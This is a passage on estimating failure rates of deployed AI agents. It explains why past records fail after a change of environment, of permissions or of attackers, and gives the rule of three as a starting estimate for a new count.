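Every method here assumes that the agent's future work resembles its past work. Users' habits change constantly, and a forecaster can adjust for that by counting each kind of task separately and giving more weight to recent data, but some changes are too large to adjust for.

The first is a new environment. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a forecast for one site into a forecast for the other. Similarly, a year of answering employees' questions provides little evidence of how often an agent will fail when dealing with the public.

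A change of permissions can be just as disruptive, even if the agent makes the same mistakes. Suppose it drafts payments for a clerk to approve, and in every 100,000 tasks it has 20 serious failures and 200 wrong drafts that the clerk catches. If the company then lets it send payments by itself, those 200 also become serious failures, and the rate rises elevenfold, to 220. A curve fitted to the earlier serious failures would not have predicted this rise.

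Attackers are the third reason to start the estimate again. Once someone circulates a trick that works on every copy of an agent, the failure rate depends on how many people try it and how soon the developer blocks it. The old record contains neither, just as the Reaper's mishap rate did not help predict its losses over Iran.

In each case the operator should start a new count for the affected tasks and keep the old forecast only for the rest. Until the new count includes a failure, the rule of three gives the first estimate. If a person checks the agent's first 3,000 payments and finds no serious errors, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000.
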